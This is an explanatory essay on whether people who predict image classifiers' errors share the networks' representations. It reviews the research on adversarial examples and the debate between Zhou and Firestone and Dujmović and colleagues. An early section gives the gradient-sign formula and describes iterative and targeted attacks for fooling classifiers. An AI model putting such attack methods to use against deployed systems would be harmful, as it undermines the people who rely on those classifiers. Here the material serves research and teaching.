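# Whether predicting neural networks' errors shows that people and networks share representations

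## What would it mean for a person and a network to share a representation?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "broom" or "sundial". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They now rival people on ordinary photographs, but they also make strange errors. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), a report on five psychology experiments, gives the example of a classifier that might label a photograph of a bird casting a shadow as a sundial. A person sees a bird in the photograph, but people with no training in the subject can often predict such errors.

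There are at least two ways to explain how people can predict a network's errors. The person and the network may register the same things in the picture, so that the person can predict the network's answer from their own impressions. Or the person may be making a sensible guess about an unfamiliar device, just as people can guess what will jam a printer without working like one themselves. Choosing between these explanations depends on what it would take for a person and a network to share a representation. A representation is an internal state of a brain or a network that stands for an input and that the system uses to respond to it.

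### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. The network consists of simple units stacked in layers. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes each unit as having two parts: a weighted sum of its inputs and an activation function that turns this sum into its output. That output is the unit's activation, and the activations of a whole layer make up the network's representation of the picture at that layer. The last layer converts activations into a probability for each possible label, and the label with the highest probability is the network's answer. For ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in most of the research on this subject, there are usually 1,000 labels.

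Engineers train the network by running labelled photographs through it, computing a loss that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that loss. Repeating this over ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs produces an accurate classifier, but leaves open which features the classifier responds to. A network learning to tell sweaters from shoes can lower the loss by using any of the features Freiesleben lists: the shape of the object, cues that people also use (such as shoelaces), reliable cues that people ignore (such as the fine texture of knitwear), and coincidental patterns in the dataset (such as the background).

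Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A standard classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels, with no separate output for resemblance. When it labels an image "sundial", it may therefore be responding to a likeness that a person would also notice, without thinking the image showed a sundial.

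### Three kinds of adversarial example

The bird photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone built or selected to make a network err. There are three kinds of adversarial example, and predicting the error requires quite different things of a person for each kind.

A perturbed image is an ordinary picture, changed slightly so that the network gives it another label. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a photograph of a panda becomes a "gibbon" after a change too small for the eye to detect. To find such a change, an attacker reverses the logic of training. Engineers who train a network hold the picture fixed and compute how the cost varies with each weight. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the cost varies with each pixel value. This list of slopes is the gradient, and the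 simplest attack takes a single step along it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel value.

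Tiny changes are enough because they add up. If a unit sums 100,000 pixel values with weights of average size 0.01, and every value moves by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7, which may be enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a very simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink, the error rate rose to 99%, though the added pattern did not look related to 3s and 7s to a human observer.

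*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a later refinement of the attack that takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the picture back within the limit on how much it may change. An attacker can also choose a particular wrong label and search for the change that raises its probability, instead of only lowering the probability of the right one.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to make fooling images, which start from nothing recognisable. The program mutated pictures at random, ran them through a network, and kept those that drew the highest confidence for some label. Some of the results look like television static and others like abstract patterns, but the network labelled many of them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The patterns do have some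 features of the objects named. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white ground, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others on the list, not everything that a baseball normally has.

The bird belongs with the natural adversarial examples, unaltered photographs that many networks misclassify. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 of them by filtering. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and discarded those that a standard network classified correctly, which left 8,925. A second filter, meant to prevent any one confusion from dominating, reduced these to 1,452, from which they picked 80 clear pictures by hand. They estimated human accuracy on the full collection at about 90%. A network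 not used in the filtering got about 2% right. This is an instance of transfer, where an input that causes an error in one system also causes one in another, and it suggests that the errors come from tendencies that many networks share. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) offers a hypothesis about one such tendency: these photographs probably contain a texture that networks strongly associate with another class. If so, a person can at least sometimes see the cue behind the error.

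### Four things "shared" can mean

A claim that a person and a network share something may be about their answers, the visible cues behind those answers, the geometry of their representations, or their concepts. These claims run roughly from weak to strong, and each can be true without the next.

Suppose two systems sort photographs of fruit, one labelling anything curved "banana" and the other anything yellow. If every banana in the collection is ripe and no other fruit is yellow or curved, their answers match perfectly. They would disagree about a green banana or a lemon. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The network could do this by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, because the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left. It did very well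 on new pictures of the same kind but no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, so it had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues warn against a tacit "same strategy assumption", which infers a human-like method from human-like performance.

The sundial example shows how easily that step can mislead. A person who predicts the label presumably relies on the shadow. But Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, based on the errors in their own collection, that networks confuse metal with sundials. If the network chose the label because of something metallic in the picture, the person would have predicted it correctly from a different cue.

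Equal accuracy does not guarantee that two systems give the same answers. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks with different training histories. It reports that pairs matched on accuracy still gave different answers on about 3% of items, and that their internal representations remained measurably different.

The third possibility concerns representational geometry, the pattern of distances between items inside a representation. For example, two networks might score objects from 0 to 1 on yellowness and curvature, so that a banana gets 1 and 1, a lemon 1 and 0, and a brown boomerang 0 and 1. Both networks answer "banana" only when both scores are high. One multiplies yellowness by three in its internal layer and the other multiplies curvature by three, but later weights undo the stretching, so the networks use the same cues and give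 the same answers. However, the banana is 1 unit from the lemon and 3 from the boomerang in the first network's internal layer, and these distances are swapped in the second's.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in simple two-layer networks without activation functions. They could arrange the internal representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs on those items. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights have much less of this freedom, so similar geometry is not always a coincidence. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that generate the same image of a skull pixel by pixel. In one of them, the skull's left-right symmetry is visible in the internal activations. Conventional training usually produces a network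 that generates the two sides through separate pathways, and disturbing the weights reveals this difference.

Two systems can share a geometry and still have different concepts. They could place a banana, a plantain and a lemon at exactly the same distances from one another, yet one could count the plantain as a banana and the other not. Matching geometry can also depend on which items the experimenter measured. If the yellower fruits in a test set are also the larger ones, a system that arranges fruit by colour and a system that arranges it by size will show much the same distances. Adding a watermelon, which is large but not yellow, would reveal the difference. Without it, the systems share geometry but not cues, which is why the ordering from weak to strong is only rough. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in their survey of the field, *Getting aligned on representational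 alignment*, that methods that compare similarities leave open how to tell whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

Freiesleben describes what concepts do rather than defining them. Someone who has a concept can judge fairly competently whether it applies to a given object, and can use it on new cases, as a child who has learned addition can solve new sums. The set of things a concept applies to is its extension. Two systems have the same concept, in the sense that matters here, when they apply it to new cases in the same way. This is a matter of degree, since a child may add positive numbers correctly but fail on negative ones.

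By that standard, classifiers and people can easily have different representations. Geirhos and colleagues note that the images a network confidently labels "guitar" include some that people see as guitars, but also abstract patterns, images that are almost pure noise, and pictures that look to people like airplanes, cats or food. Years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded from such behaviour that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts".

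In the full sense, a person and a network share a representation if they encode inputs by the same features or relations, and therefore extend their categories to new cases in the same way. Agreement on new cases is good evidence for this, but matching outputs can have different internal causes, as with the skull networks. The full sense is also the one that matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must first align the concepts they use to understand the world. A machine that agreed with people about every familiar case of harm but disagreed about unfamiliar ones would not meet that condition.

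### How researchers look for it

Three kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Some researchers ask people to predict how a network labelled an image, usually an image the network got wrong. Others show people images altered to fool networks and check whether people's judgements shift in the same direction, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) did in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Others compare the representational geometry of networks with people's similarity judgements or brain activity.

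Much of the behavioural work relies on forced choice, in which a participant must pick one of the options given. In Zhou and Firestone's prediction task, participants learned that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes surprisingly. They then saw a picture with two labels beneath it and guessed which one the machine had produced. The wrong option is called the foil, and in the basic version the experimenters drew it at random from the labels of the other pictures. The usual summary is the agreement rate, the average share of trials on which a person picks the machine's answer.

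An agreement rate means little without the chance level, the rate that blind guessing would produce. Chance is 50% with two options, 12.5% with eight, and about 2% with 48, the largest number Zhou and Firestone offered. Participants can also beat chance without recognising anything. A participant shown an orange-yellow blob and the labels "bagel" and "pinwheel" can choose "bagel" on colour alone. With four options, someone who rules out two by colour and guesses between the other two will agree with the machine half the time, twice the chance level.

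The choice of foils therefore determines how much a participant has to share with the network to succeed. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers give the example of a fooling image that contains a fluorescent orange curve and that a network labels "volcano". With random foils, participants can pick that label from the colour alone. But colour no longer helps when they set "volcano" beside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", since these objects can all show the same glowing orange. The network had 1,000 labels to choose from, including those three, and still gave "volcano" a probability above 99%.

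## Can people guess how a network labels an image made to fool it?

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that evolutionary algorithms can produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" that networks confidently label as familiar objects. They had not asked people to judge the images. They thought someone who already knew the label might see a trace of the object, but that nobody would come up with the label unprompted.

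The psychologists Zhou and Firestone suspected that many images made to fool a network do resemble the objects the network names. In 2019 they published eight experiments with 1,800 participants, who chose the network's label more often than expected by chance. The following year Dujmović and colleagues, also psychologists, reanalysed the data, ran five more experiments and described the agreement as weak. The two groups' results are mostly consistent. They disagree about which number to report and which wrong labels to offer participants alongside the network's.

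### Eight experiments

Zhou and Firestone ran all the experiments online, with 200 people in each except the last, which had 400. In all but one, participants had to guess the machine's answer. After excluding people who quit early or typically answered in under a second, they were left with 161 to 195 people per experiment, and 368 in the last.

The basic experiment used 48 fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against AlexNet, a network from 2012. These images had visible patterns, unlike fooling images that look like television static. The program that evolved them mutated a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so a single mutation could add a symmetry or repeat a motif across the whole picture. Participants saw each image above two labels, the network's and one chosen at random. They picked the network's label on 74% of trials, compared with the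 50% expected from guessing. Of the participants, 98% beat chance, and the group as a whole did so on 45 of the 48 images. On the other three, people tended to prefer the random label.

Because colour alone might explain this result, Zhou and Firestone repeated the experiment with the network's second choice as the foil. For a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel", the second choice was "pretzel", which is also curved and golden. Agreement fell but stayed above chance for 91% of participants and 71% of images. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" that separate the network's first choice from close competitors. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that the second choice was a close competitor for people. The network generally gave its first choice a probability above 99%, so all the other labels shared less than 1%, and the one ranked second need not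 be the alternative that people would find most plausible.

In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer as before. Another group was not told about a machine and was asked "What is this?" about each picture, with the same 48 labels. The results were almost identical, with 88% of the first group and 90% of the second matching the network at above-chance rates. Zhou and Firestone take this to mean that the agreement does not depend on the unusual instructions. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that reanalyzed the published data, suggests that participants may have chosen the label that best fitted the picture in every version, without reasoning about a machine. The experiments cannot distinguish between these interpretations.

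Static-like images should be a harder test. Nguyen and colleagues made them by mutating each pixel separately, but after 20,000 generations their program had found images that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence for only 45 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Zhou and Firestone used eight of these images and reversed the task. All eight stayed on the screen while participants saw one label at a time, with five photographs of the object, and picked the image that matched it best. They picked the image the network had given that label on 29% of trials, against a chance level of 12.5%, and did better than chance on every image. On close inspection, each image has a small blob, often near the centre, that people can compare with the photographs.

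Participants also improved from the first trial to the last. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity with such images helps. According to the blog post, participants may instead have ruled out images they had already used. Elimination can magnify a real ability to match some of the images, but it could not produce the result on its own. Someone who assigns eight labels to eight images at random, using each image once, still gets one right on average, or 12.5%.

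The last three experiments used images of recognisable things that an attacker had altered:

- **Digits.** Participants saw 100 handwritten digits, altered to fool a small digit-reading network called LeNet, and guessed which wrong digit the machine had reported. They were right 16% of the time, against a chance level of 11%. The blog post shows that they tended to answer "8" whatever the machine's answer had been, so this result is weak evidence of insight into the machine.
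- **Photographs with an altered corner.** An attack had changed only a small patch at the edge of each of 22 photographs, so that a network labelled a subway train "milk can", for example. Participants preferred the network's label to a random foil on 73% of trials. The creators of this attack had already noticed that the patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target, so some participants may simply have seen a tiny milk can.
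- **Three-dimensional objects.** The experimenters showed three views each of 106 computer-rendered objects whose surface texture an attacker had changed, such as an orange that a network labelled "power drill". Participants chose the network's label over a random foil on about 60% of trials.

Zhou and Firestone drew the modest conclusion that human intuition is a more reliable guide to machine errors than researchers had imagined. They added that people and machines must use, or be able to use, somewhat similar features to match images with labels. They did not assume that participants had recognised most of the images. The golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball or a roof, but it does not look like an actual bagel. Participants and the classifier both had to choose from a list, so they may only have been picking the best label available.

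### Why 90% of people can beat chance while agreeing 10% of the time

Zhou and Firestone gave an agreement rate only for their basic experiment. For the others, they reported the shares of participants and images with above-chance agreement. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the agreement rate for all eight experiments, and the two kinds of figure look very different.

| Experiment | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Agreement rate | Chance level of agreement |
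|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images, random foil | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same images, network's second choice as foil | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 static-like images | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
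| 22 photographs with an altered corner | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 rendered objects | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

The contrast is greatest in the two experiments with 48 labels. A participant who guesses at random among 48 labels for each of 48 images will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. The average participant had fewer than five matches, and none of the 335 participants in the two experiments reached 24.

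To show how lenient this measure is, Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would score on it. The probability that a blind guesser makes exactly k matches follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

Here C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 48 trials are matches. The formula gives a 36.4% chance of no matches and a 37.2% chance of exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the people with exactly one match gives 26.4% + 18.6% = 45%, which is the share of a blindfolded group that would count as agreeing with the network.

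By the same formula, if every participant had a 10% chance of matching the network on each image, about 98% of them would count as above chance, so the measure approaches its ceiling even when matches are rare. A score of 88% or 90% is therefore what one would expect from people who usually disagree with the network but match it slightly more often than blind guessers.

A stricter count in the blog post includes only participants whose own scores were too high for luck to be a plausible explanation. By this standard, 81% of participants beat chance in the basic experiment, 31% when the foil was the network's second choice, and 47% when they guessed among 48 labels. Only about 2.5% of people would qualify by luck alone, so these effects are still substantial. The figure was 8% for the static-like images, but each person had only eight trials with them and needed about five matches to qualify.

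Averages also hide large differences between images. When participants chose from 48 labels for each image, Dujmović and colleagues found that a few images, such as the "chainlink fence", drew high agreement because they plainly show the object. Others, such as a "computer keyboard" made of repeating rectangles, show a feature that the object shares with many others. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was not reliably above chance.

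Ranked by how many participants chose it, the network's label came ninth or tenth out of 48 on average, and it was the most popular choice for only a fifth to a quarter of the images. Participants who had deciphered the images should have done better, but this is still far above chance, since a random label would rank between 24th and 25th on average and come first about 2% of the time. Participants seem to have ruled out many of the labels without working out which one the network chose. Someone who narrowed the 48 labels to ten plausible ones and then guessed would match the network 10% of the time, which is the rate that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

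### Harder foils and different images

If people rule out some labels and then guess, their success should depend on which labels are offered alongside the network's. A participant who rules out r of n labels, but not the network's, and guesses at random among the rest will choose the network's label with probability 1/(n − r). Ruling out two of four labels, for example, gives a 50% chance.

Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the original 48 images, giving participants four labels to choose from for each. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, 100 participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected if they ruled out two labels and guessed between the other two. Another 100 participants saw alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" where the network's label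 was "volcano". They agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The second result is needed to interpret the first. Participants could also have reached 50% by identifying a third of the images and guessing at the rest, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2. But someone who had identified a volcano would still choose "volcano" when the alternatives were also orange and glowing, so participants who could identify a third of the images would still have scored about 50%. On this model, their score of 28.5% means that they identified only about 5% of the images.

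The researchers chose the foils by eye, so they may have picked labels that fit some images better than the network's label does. Firestone, who reviewed the paper for the journal *eLife*, called this almost a form of "double-dipping", because people had selected the labels that other people would find tempting. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged the risk. They claim only that people cannot single out one category from images that the network labels with more than 99% confidence, not that agreement would fall to chance if participants could see all 1,000 labels.

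The next experiment tested whether people and networks share at least some categories. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each label, and 100 people chose the ones that looked most and least like the named object. New participants then saw either the best or the worst images, with random foils. Their agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. For "tile roof", agreement was 75% on one image and about 17% on another. People who shared the network's categories should do reasonably well on both the best and the worst images.

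In another experiment, participants chose among ten labels for images made to fool one of two kinds of network, one trained on ImageNet photographs and the other on handwritten digits. Random guessing would match the network's label 10% of the time. Participants matched the ImageNet network about 26% of the time. They matched the digit network 13.5% of the time when the image had regular patterns and 10.4% when it looked like static. Dujmović and colleagues attribute the small excess over chance for the patterned images to a habit of answering "0" or "1".

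*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an early version of this work, also reports people's confidence ratings, which were far below the network's average of 99.6%. Agreement ranged from 5% to 59% across the ten patterned ImageNet images.

The clearest failure came with static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made themselves. They started with random pixels and followed the gradient of AlexNet or a later network, ResNet-18, until the network gave a chosen label with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images alongside photographs of an object and picked the one they thought contained it. Their agreement with the network was at the chance level of 33%, and no single image reliably beat chance. The method of making the static therefore matters a great deal, since people could sometimes match the evolved images, perhaps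 because of their central blobs.

Dujmović and colleagues added a final experiment after reviewers objected that networks often disagree with each other about such images, so their disagreement with people proves little. They searched 10,000 evolved images for ones that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, and kept 20. They also chose the foils more carefully, basing them on labels that 20 other people had suggested for each image. Participants again beat chance with random foils but fell slightly below it with competitive foils, although two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time.

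Dujmović and colleagues put the probability that a random person and a random network would agree on these images at about 10%. That is hard to reconcile with their statistical test, which implies that participants chose the networks' label only a few percentage points less often than the 25% expected by chance. On either figure, people chose the label that nearly all the networks gave no more often than expected by chance. Their answers were not just random, though, because they agreed with one another more than with the networks.

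### Firestone's review and the reply

*eLife* published Firestone's signed review together with the response from Dujmović and colleagues. His main complaint was that they had attacked a claim he and Zhou never made. Zhou and Firestone had used their 2019 experiments to test the phrase "totally unrecognizable", and they concluded only that the phrase was wrong. That conclusion does not require high agreement. Firestone also quoted a private message in which Nguyen conceded that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

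Choosing a measure is like choosing how to test the claim that diets are totally ineffective. One can calculate the average weight that a group of dieters lost, or count how many of them lost any. If 95% lost some, the claim is false, even if most lost only a pound. The average could mislead, because large losses by a few people might hide small gains by the majority. Firestone acknowledged that the count does not show how much weight anyone lost, and thought it best to use both measures.

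Firestone also argued that the blindfold calculation makes the 88% result more impressive than it looks, if 45% of blind guessers score above chance rather than the 50% most readers would assume. This is a valid point about whether people do better than chance, but it does not make their agreement with the network any closer. Participants still chose a different label from the network on about nine images out of ten.

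In their response, Dujmović and colleagues withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound" from their draft and agreed that the two measures answer different questions and that their findings are consistent with the modest conclusion. However, they pointed out that the 2019 paper opens by asking whether the human mind resembles the machines and contains stronger statements, including one about "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices". They also disputed the reading of Nguyen and colleagues, who had written only that it is possible to produce totally unrecognisable images, as the images that people failed to decipher suggest.

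The two sides came closest to agreeing about the role of superficial features. Firestone wrote that both groups believe participants make educated guesses from cues such as colour. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2019 paper had raised this explanation and used the experiment with the network's second choice to reject it.

Firestone and Dujmović and colleagues differed little in practice, as their disagreement over one label shows. Participants had been reluctant to call a picture with a red patch in the middle a "lesser panda". Firestone suggested that they did not know the term and would have chosen "red panda", ImageNet's other name for the animal. Dujmović and colleagues replied that this would prove their point, since people would then be choosing the label for the colour in its name.

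Both sides now accept that average agreement was above chance in all eight original experiments, that it varies greatly from image to image, and that it falls when the foils are closer to the picture. They also accept that participants performed at chance on the new static-like images, which Firestone called the paper's most interesting contribution. They still dispute whether above-chance agreement points to any important similarity between people and networks.

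### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone did not expect people to decipher every adversarial example. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They attribute this more to the limits of human eyesight than to human concepts. The change is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, but the network receives the exact numbers. Slightly rotating or resizing such a picture also usually restores the correct label.

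Their "knowable noise" conjecture therefore has three conditions. The altered pattern must be visible to a physical sensor such as the eye. The image must be robust and transferable, so that it keeps its effect when someone rotates it or shows it to another network. And the system under attack must match human accuracy on a wide range of images. They predict that when all three conditions hold, the attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target.

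Dujmović and colleagues rejected eyesight as the main explanation for people's failures. The same algorithm produced the images that people did best and worst on, and they saw no reason to think that the network used invisible details only in the ones people could not decipher. Other attacks change an object's colours or turn it to an unusual angle, which anyone can see. Firestone agreed that eyesight does not explain the results for the patterned images, but thought it might for the new static-like ones, citing experiments with briefly flashed pictures in which the attack accounted for properties of the primate retina.

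The conjecture is difficult to test. The 20 images that fooled nearly all of the ten networks are visible and transferable, so they come close to meeting its conditions. People judged them to resemble the target more than random alternatives, but not more than well-chosen ones, and it is unclear from the conjecture which comparison counts. Another condition is that the network has human-level accuracy. The version of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues used for the original 48 images arguably failed to meet it, since its first answer was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs. And because the prediction is only of a tendency, nobody can refute it by picking images that people fail to decipher. A fair test would need a random sample of an attack's output and a rule, set in advance, for choosing the alternatives.

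### Newer networks

Most of the networks in this dispute date from the 2010s, and LeNet is older. No one appears to have repeated the prediction task on fooling images with current vision models. The closest recent studies test related questions.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed pictures by at least a set amount while keeping the network's original, correct answer. This reverses the usual attack, which alters the network's answer with a small change. As Borji raised the minimum change, photographs turned into coloured noise, yet the network's confidence stayed near 100%. Most of these images fooled only the network they were made for. A second network gave the original label to only about 10% of those based on ImageNet photographs. They therefore fail the transfer condition, and the knowable noise conjecture makes no prediction about them. The direct evidence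 from people is also very thin, because it comes from a pilot with five participants.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used four robust networks, trained on perturbed images so that small changes would no longer alter their answers. They used an image generator to help search for pictures on which two of these networks disagree, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "golden retriever". They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. As in the "What is this?" version of Zhou and Firestone's task, participants chose the label they thought fit the picture rather than guessing a machine's answer.

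On pictures made to divide one network from another, each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average across networks had to be close to 50%, because whichever label a person chose agreed with one network of the pair and disagreed with the other. The narrow range does show that people did not consistently side with any one network. People mostly agreed with each other, since the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

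Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. On average, they matched a participant's choice 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues searched specifically for pictures on which robust networks disagree.

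## Can people predict errors on ordinary photographs and by language models?

People who rely on image classifiers or chatbots usually give them ordinary inputs, rather than pictures altered by an attacker, and have to judge whether an answer will be right before checking it. Researchers have studied how well people make these judgments for photographs, questions about photographs, school mathematics and general-knowledge tests. People do well on some of these tasks and worse than a coin toss on others.

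### Photographs that nobody altered

The experiments in *When will AI misclassify?* used natural adversarial examples. In the first, people with no special knowledge accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They might have done this just by noticing that some photographs show unusual examples of a category. Experiments 2 to 4 therefore tested whether people could also predict which wrong labels machines would give. For example, noticing that a straw beach umbrella is unusual isn't enough to predict that a machine might label it "broom". Participants could predict these labels too.

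The first four experiments offered two options on each trial. The fifth showed photographs one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to how a person would supervise a machine, and participants still anticipated the errors. The paper concludes that ordinary people can intuit how easy or hard a photograph is to classify.

The choice of photographs probably helped people predict the errors. Natural adversarial examples are among the hardest photographs for machines, and telling them from photographs that machines get right is easier than ranking the many pictures in between.

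A different version of the task gave nearly the opposite result. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) showed 160 people photographs with two labels each and asked which label ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had chosen. Some of the photographs came from the collection that Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered. Whenever the network was wrong, the two options were its label and the true one.

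A quarter of the participants got no explanation of the network's behaviour. The statistical model that Folke and colleagues fitted to the data implies that a typical person in this group picked the network's wrong label about 26% of the time on natural adversarial examples and 27% of the time on other misclassified photographs. When the network had been right, the same person picked its label about 97% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50% throughout, so participants usually expected the network to label photographs as they would themselves, rather than just being unsure about its errors.

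The same research group had already found this pattern in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021). In that experiment, 76 people who saw no explanations each predicted a network's answers for about 150 ImageNet photographs. They predicted its answer 85% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong, or 50% overall, because the experiment contained twice as many errors as correct answers. Someone who always recognised the object, and assumed that the network did too, would have scored 100% on the correct answers, 0% on the errors and 33% overall. The gap between correct answers and errors was widest for familiar categories, since people are more willing to believe that a network has confused two categories, such as Yorkshire and silky terriers, if they cannot tell them apart themselves.

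These results are compatible with the success in *When will AI misclassify?*, because a person can rank photographs correctly and still bet on the wrong outcome. Suppose someone believes that a network is right about 99% of clear photographs and 70% of odd ones. They can tell that an odd photograph is more likely to be misclassified than a clear one, but they should still bet that the network got the odd one right. If they have overestimated the network's accuracy on odd photographs, that bet will often be wrong even though their ranking is correct.

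In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told online workers that an algorithm had misidentified a photograph, so the workers did not have to judge whether it had made an error. They gave the workers the photograph and its correct label, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from five labels. Workers who saw no machine-generated interpretations were right 81% of the time in one experiment and 73% in another. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

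That result is less impressive because Shen and Huang drew the foils at random from ImageNet's other labels. If the correct label is a breed of terrier and only one of the five options is a dog, a worker can choose it without looking at the picture. Dujmović and colleagues had found the same weakness in experiments with fooling images. The breakdown by type of error supports the same doubt. In the second experiment, workers correctly guessed 84% of the labels when the network had confused two similar-looking things, 59% when it had apparently inferred an object from its surroundings (such as a shower curtain in a bathroom that had none), and 52% when it had apparently judged by one part of an object (as when a restaurant's dome resembled the canopy of a rickshaw).

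### Learning a system's habits

In these experiments people guessed about an unfamiliar machine without being told whether they were right. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) studied the effect of telling them. Its network answered written questions about pictures by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. On a standard test, the network was right about 62% of the time and people 83%.

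Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguished two tasks. In failure prediction, participants judged whether the network would answer a question correctly. In knowledge prediction, they had to name its exact answer. Knowledge prediction is much harder, partly because the network could not decline a question. If it was asked about the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it might name a prominent colour from the rest of the scene. The researchers deliberately included mismatched questions of this kind in knowledge prediction.

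In a preliminary study, 88 participants initially overestimated the network, expecting it to answer 75% of questions correctly when it answered 62%. They were especially optimistic about counting, which such networks did badly.

In the main study, each participant saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 different pictures. Some participants learned the network's actual performance or answer after each of the first 50 pictures, and everyone then made predictions for the other 50 without feedback. Feedback raised accuracy from 63% to 76% in failure prediction and from 21% to 51% in knowledge prediction. The comparison included only 28 people, divided among seven questions and both tasks, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

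Participants learned the network's tendencies. It tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. When asked the time, it gave answers like "daytime" instead of reading a clock. It based its counts of people on the rough layout of the scene. A person can discover these tendencies by watching how the network answers.

A fixed rule can also exploit a network's habits, so a fair test of insight is whether people predict better than such a rule. In failure prediction, the obvious rule is to always predict that the network will be right. In knowledge prediction, it is to always predict the network's most common answer to the question. The table compares people with these rules and adds an experiment on a classifier that sorted pictures into baseball and other subjects.

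| Task | People's accuracy | Accuracy of the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Will the network answer correctly? No feedback | 62.7% | 58.3% |
| Same task, after 50 pictures with feedback | 75.8% | 58.3% |
| What exactly will it answer? No feedback | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Same task, after 50 pictures with feedback | 51.1% | 31.4% |
| Will the baseball classifier be right? Last 20 of 60 pictures, with feedback | 64% | 70% |
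| Same task, with similar pictures shown alongside | 71.5% | 70% |

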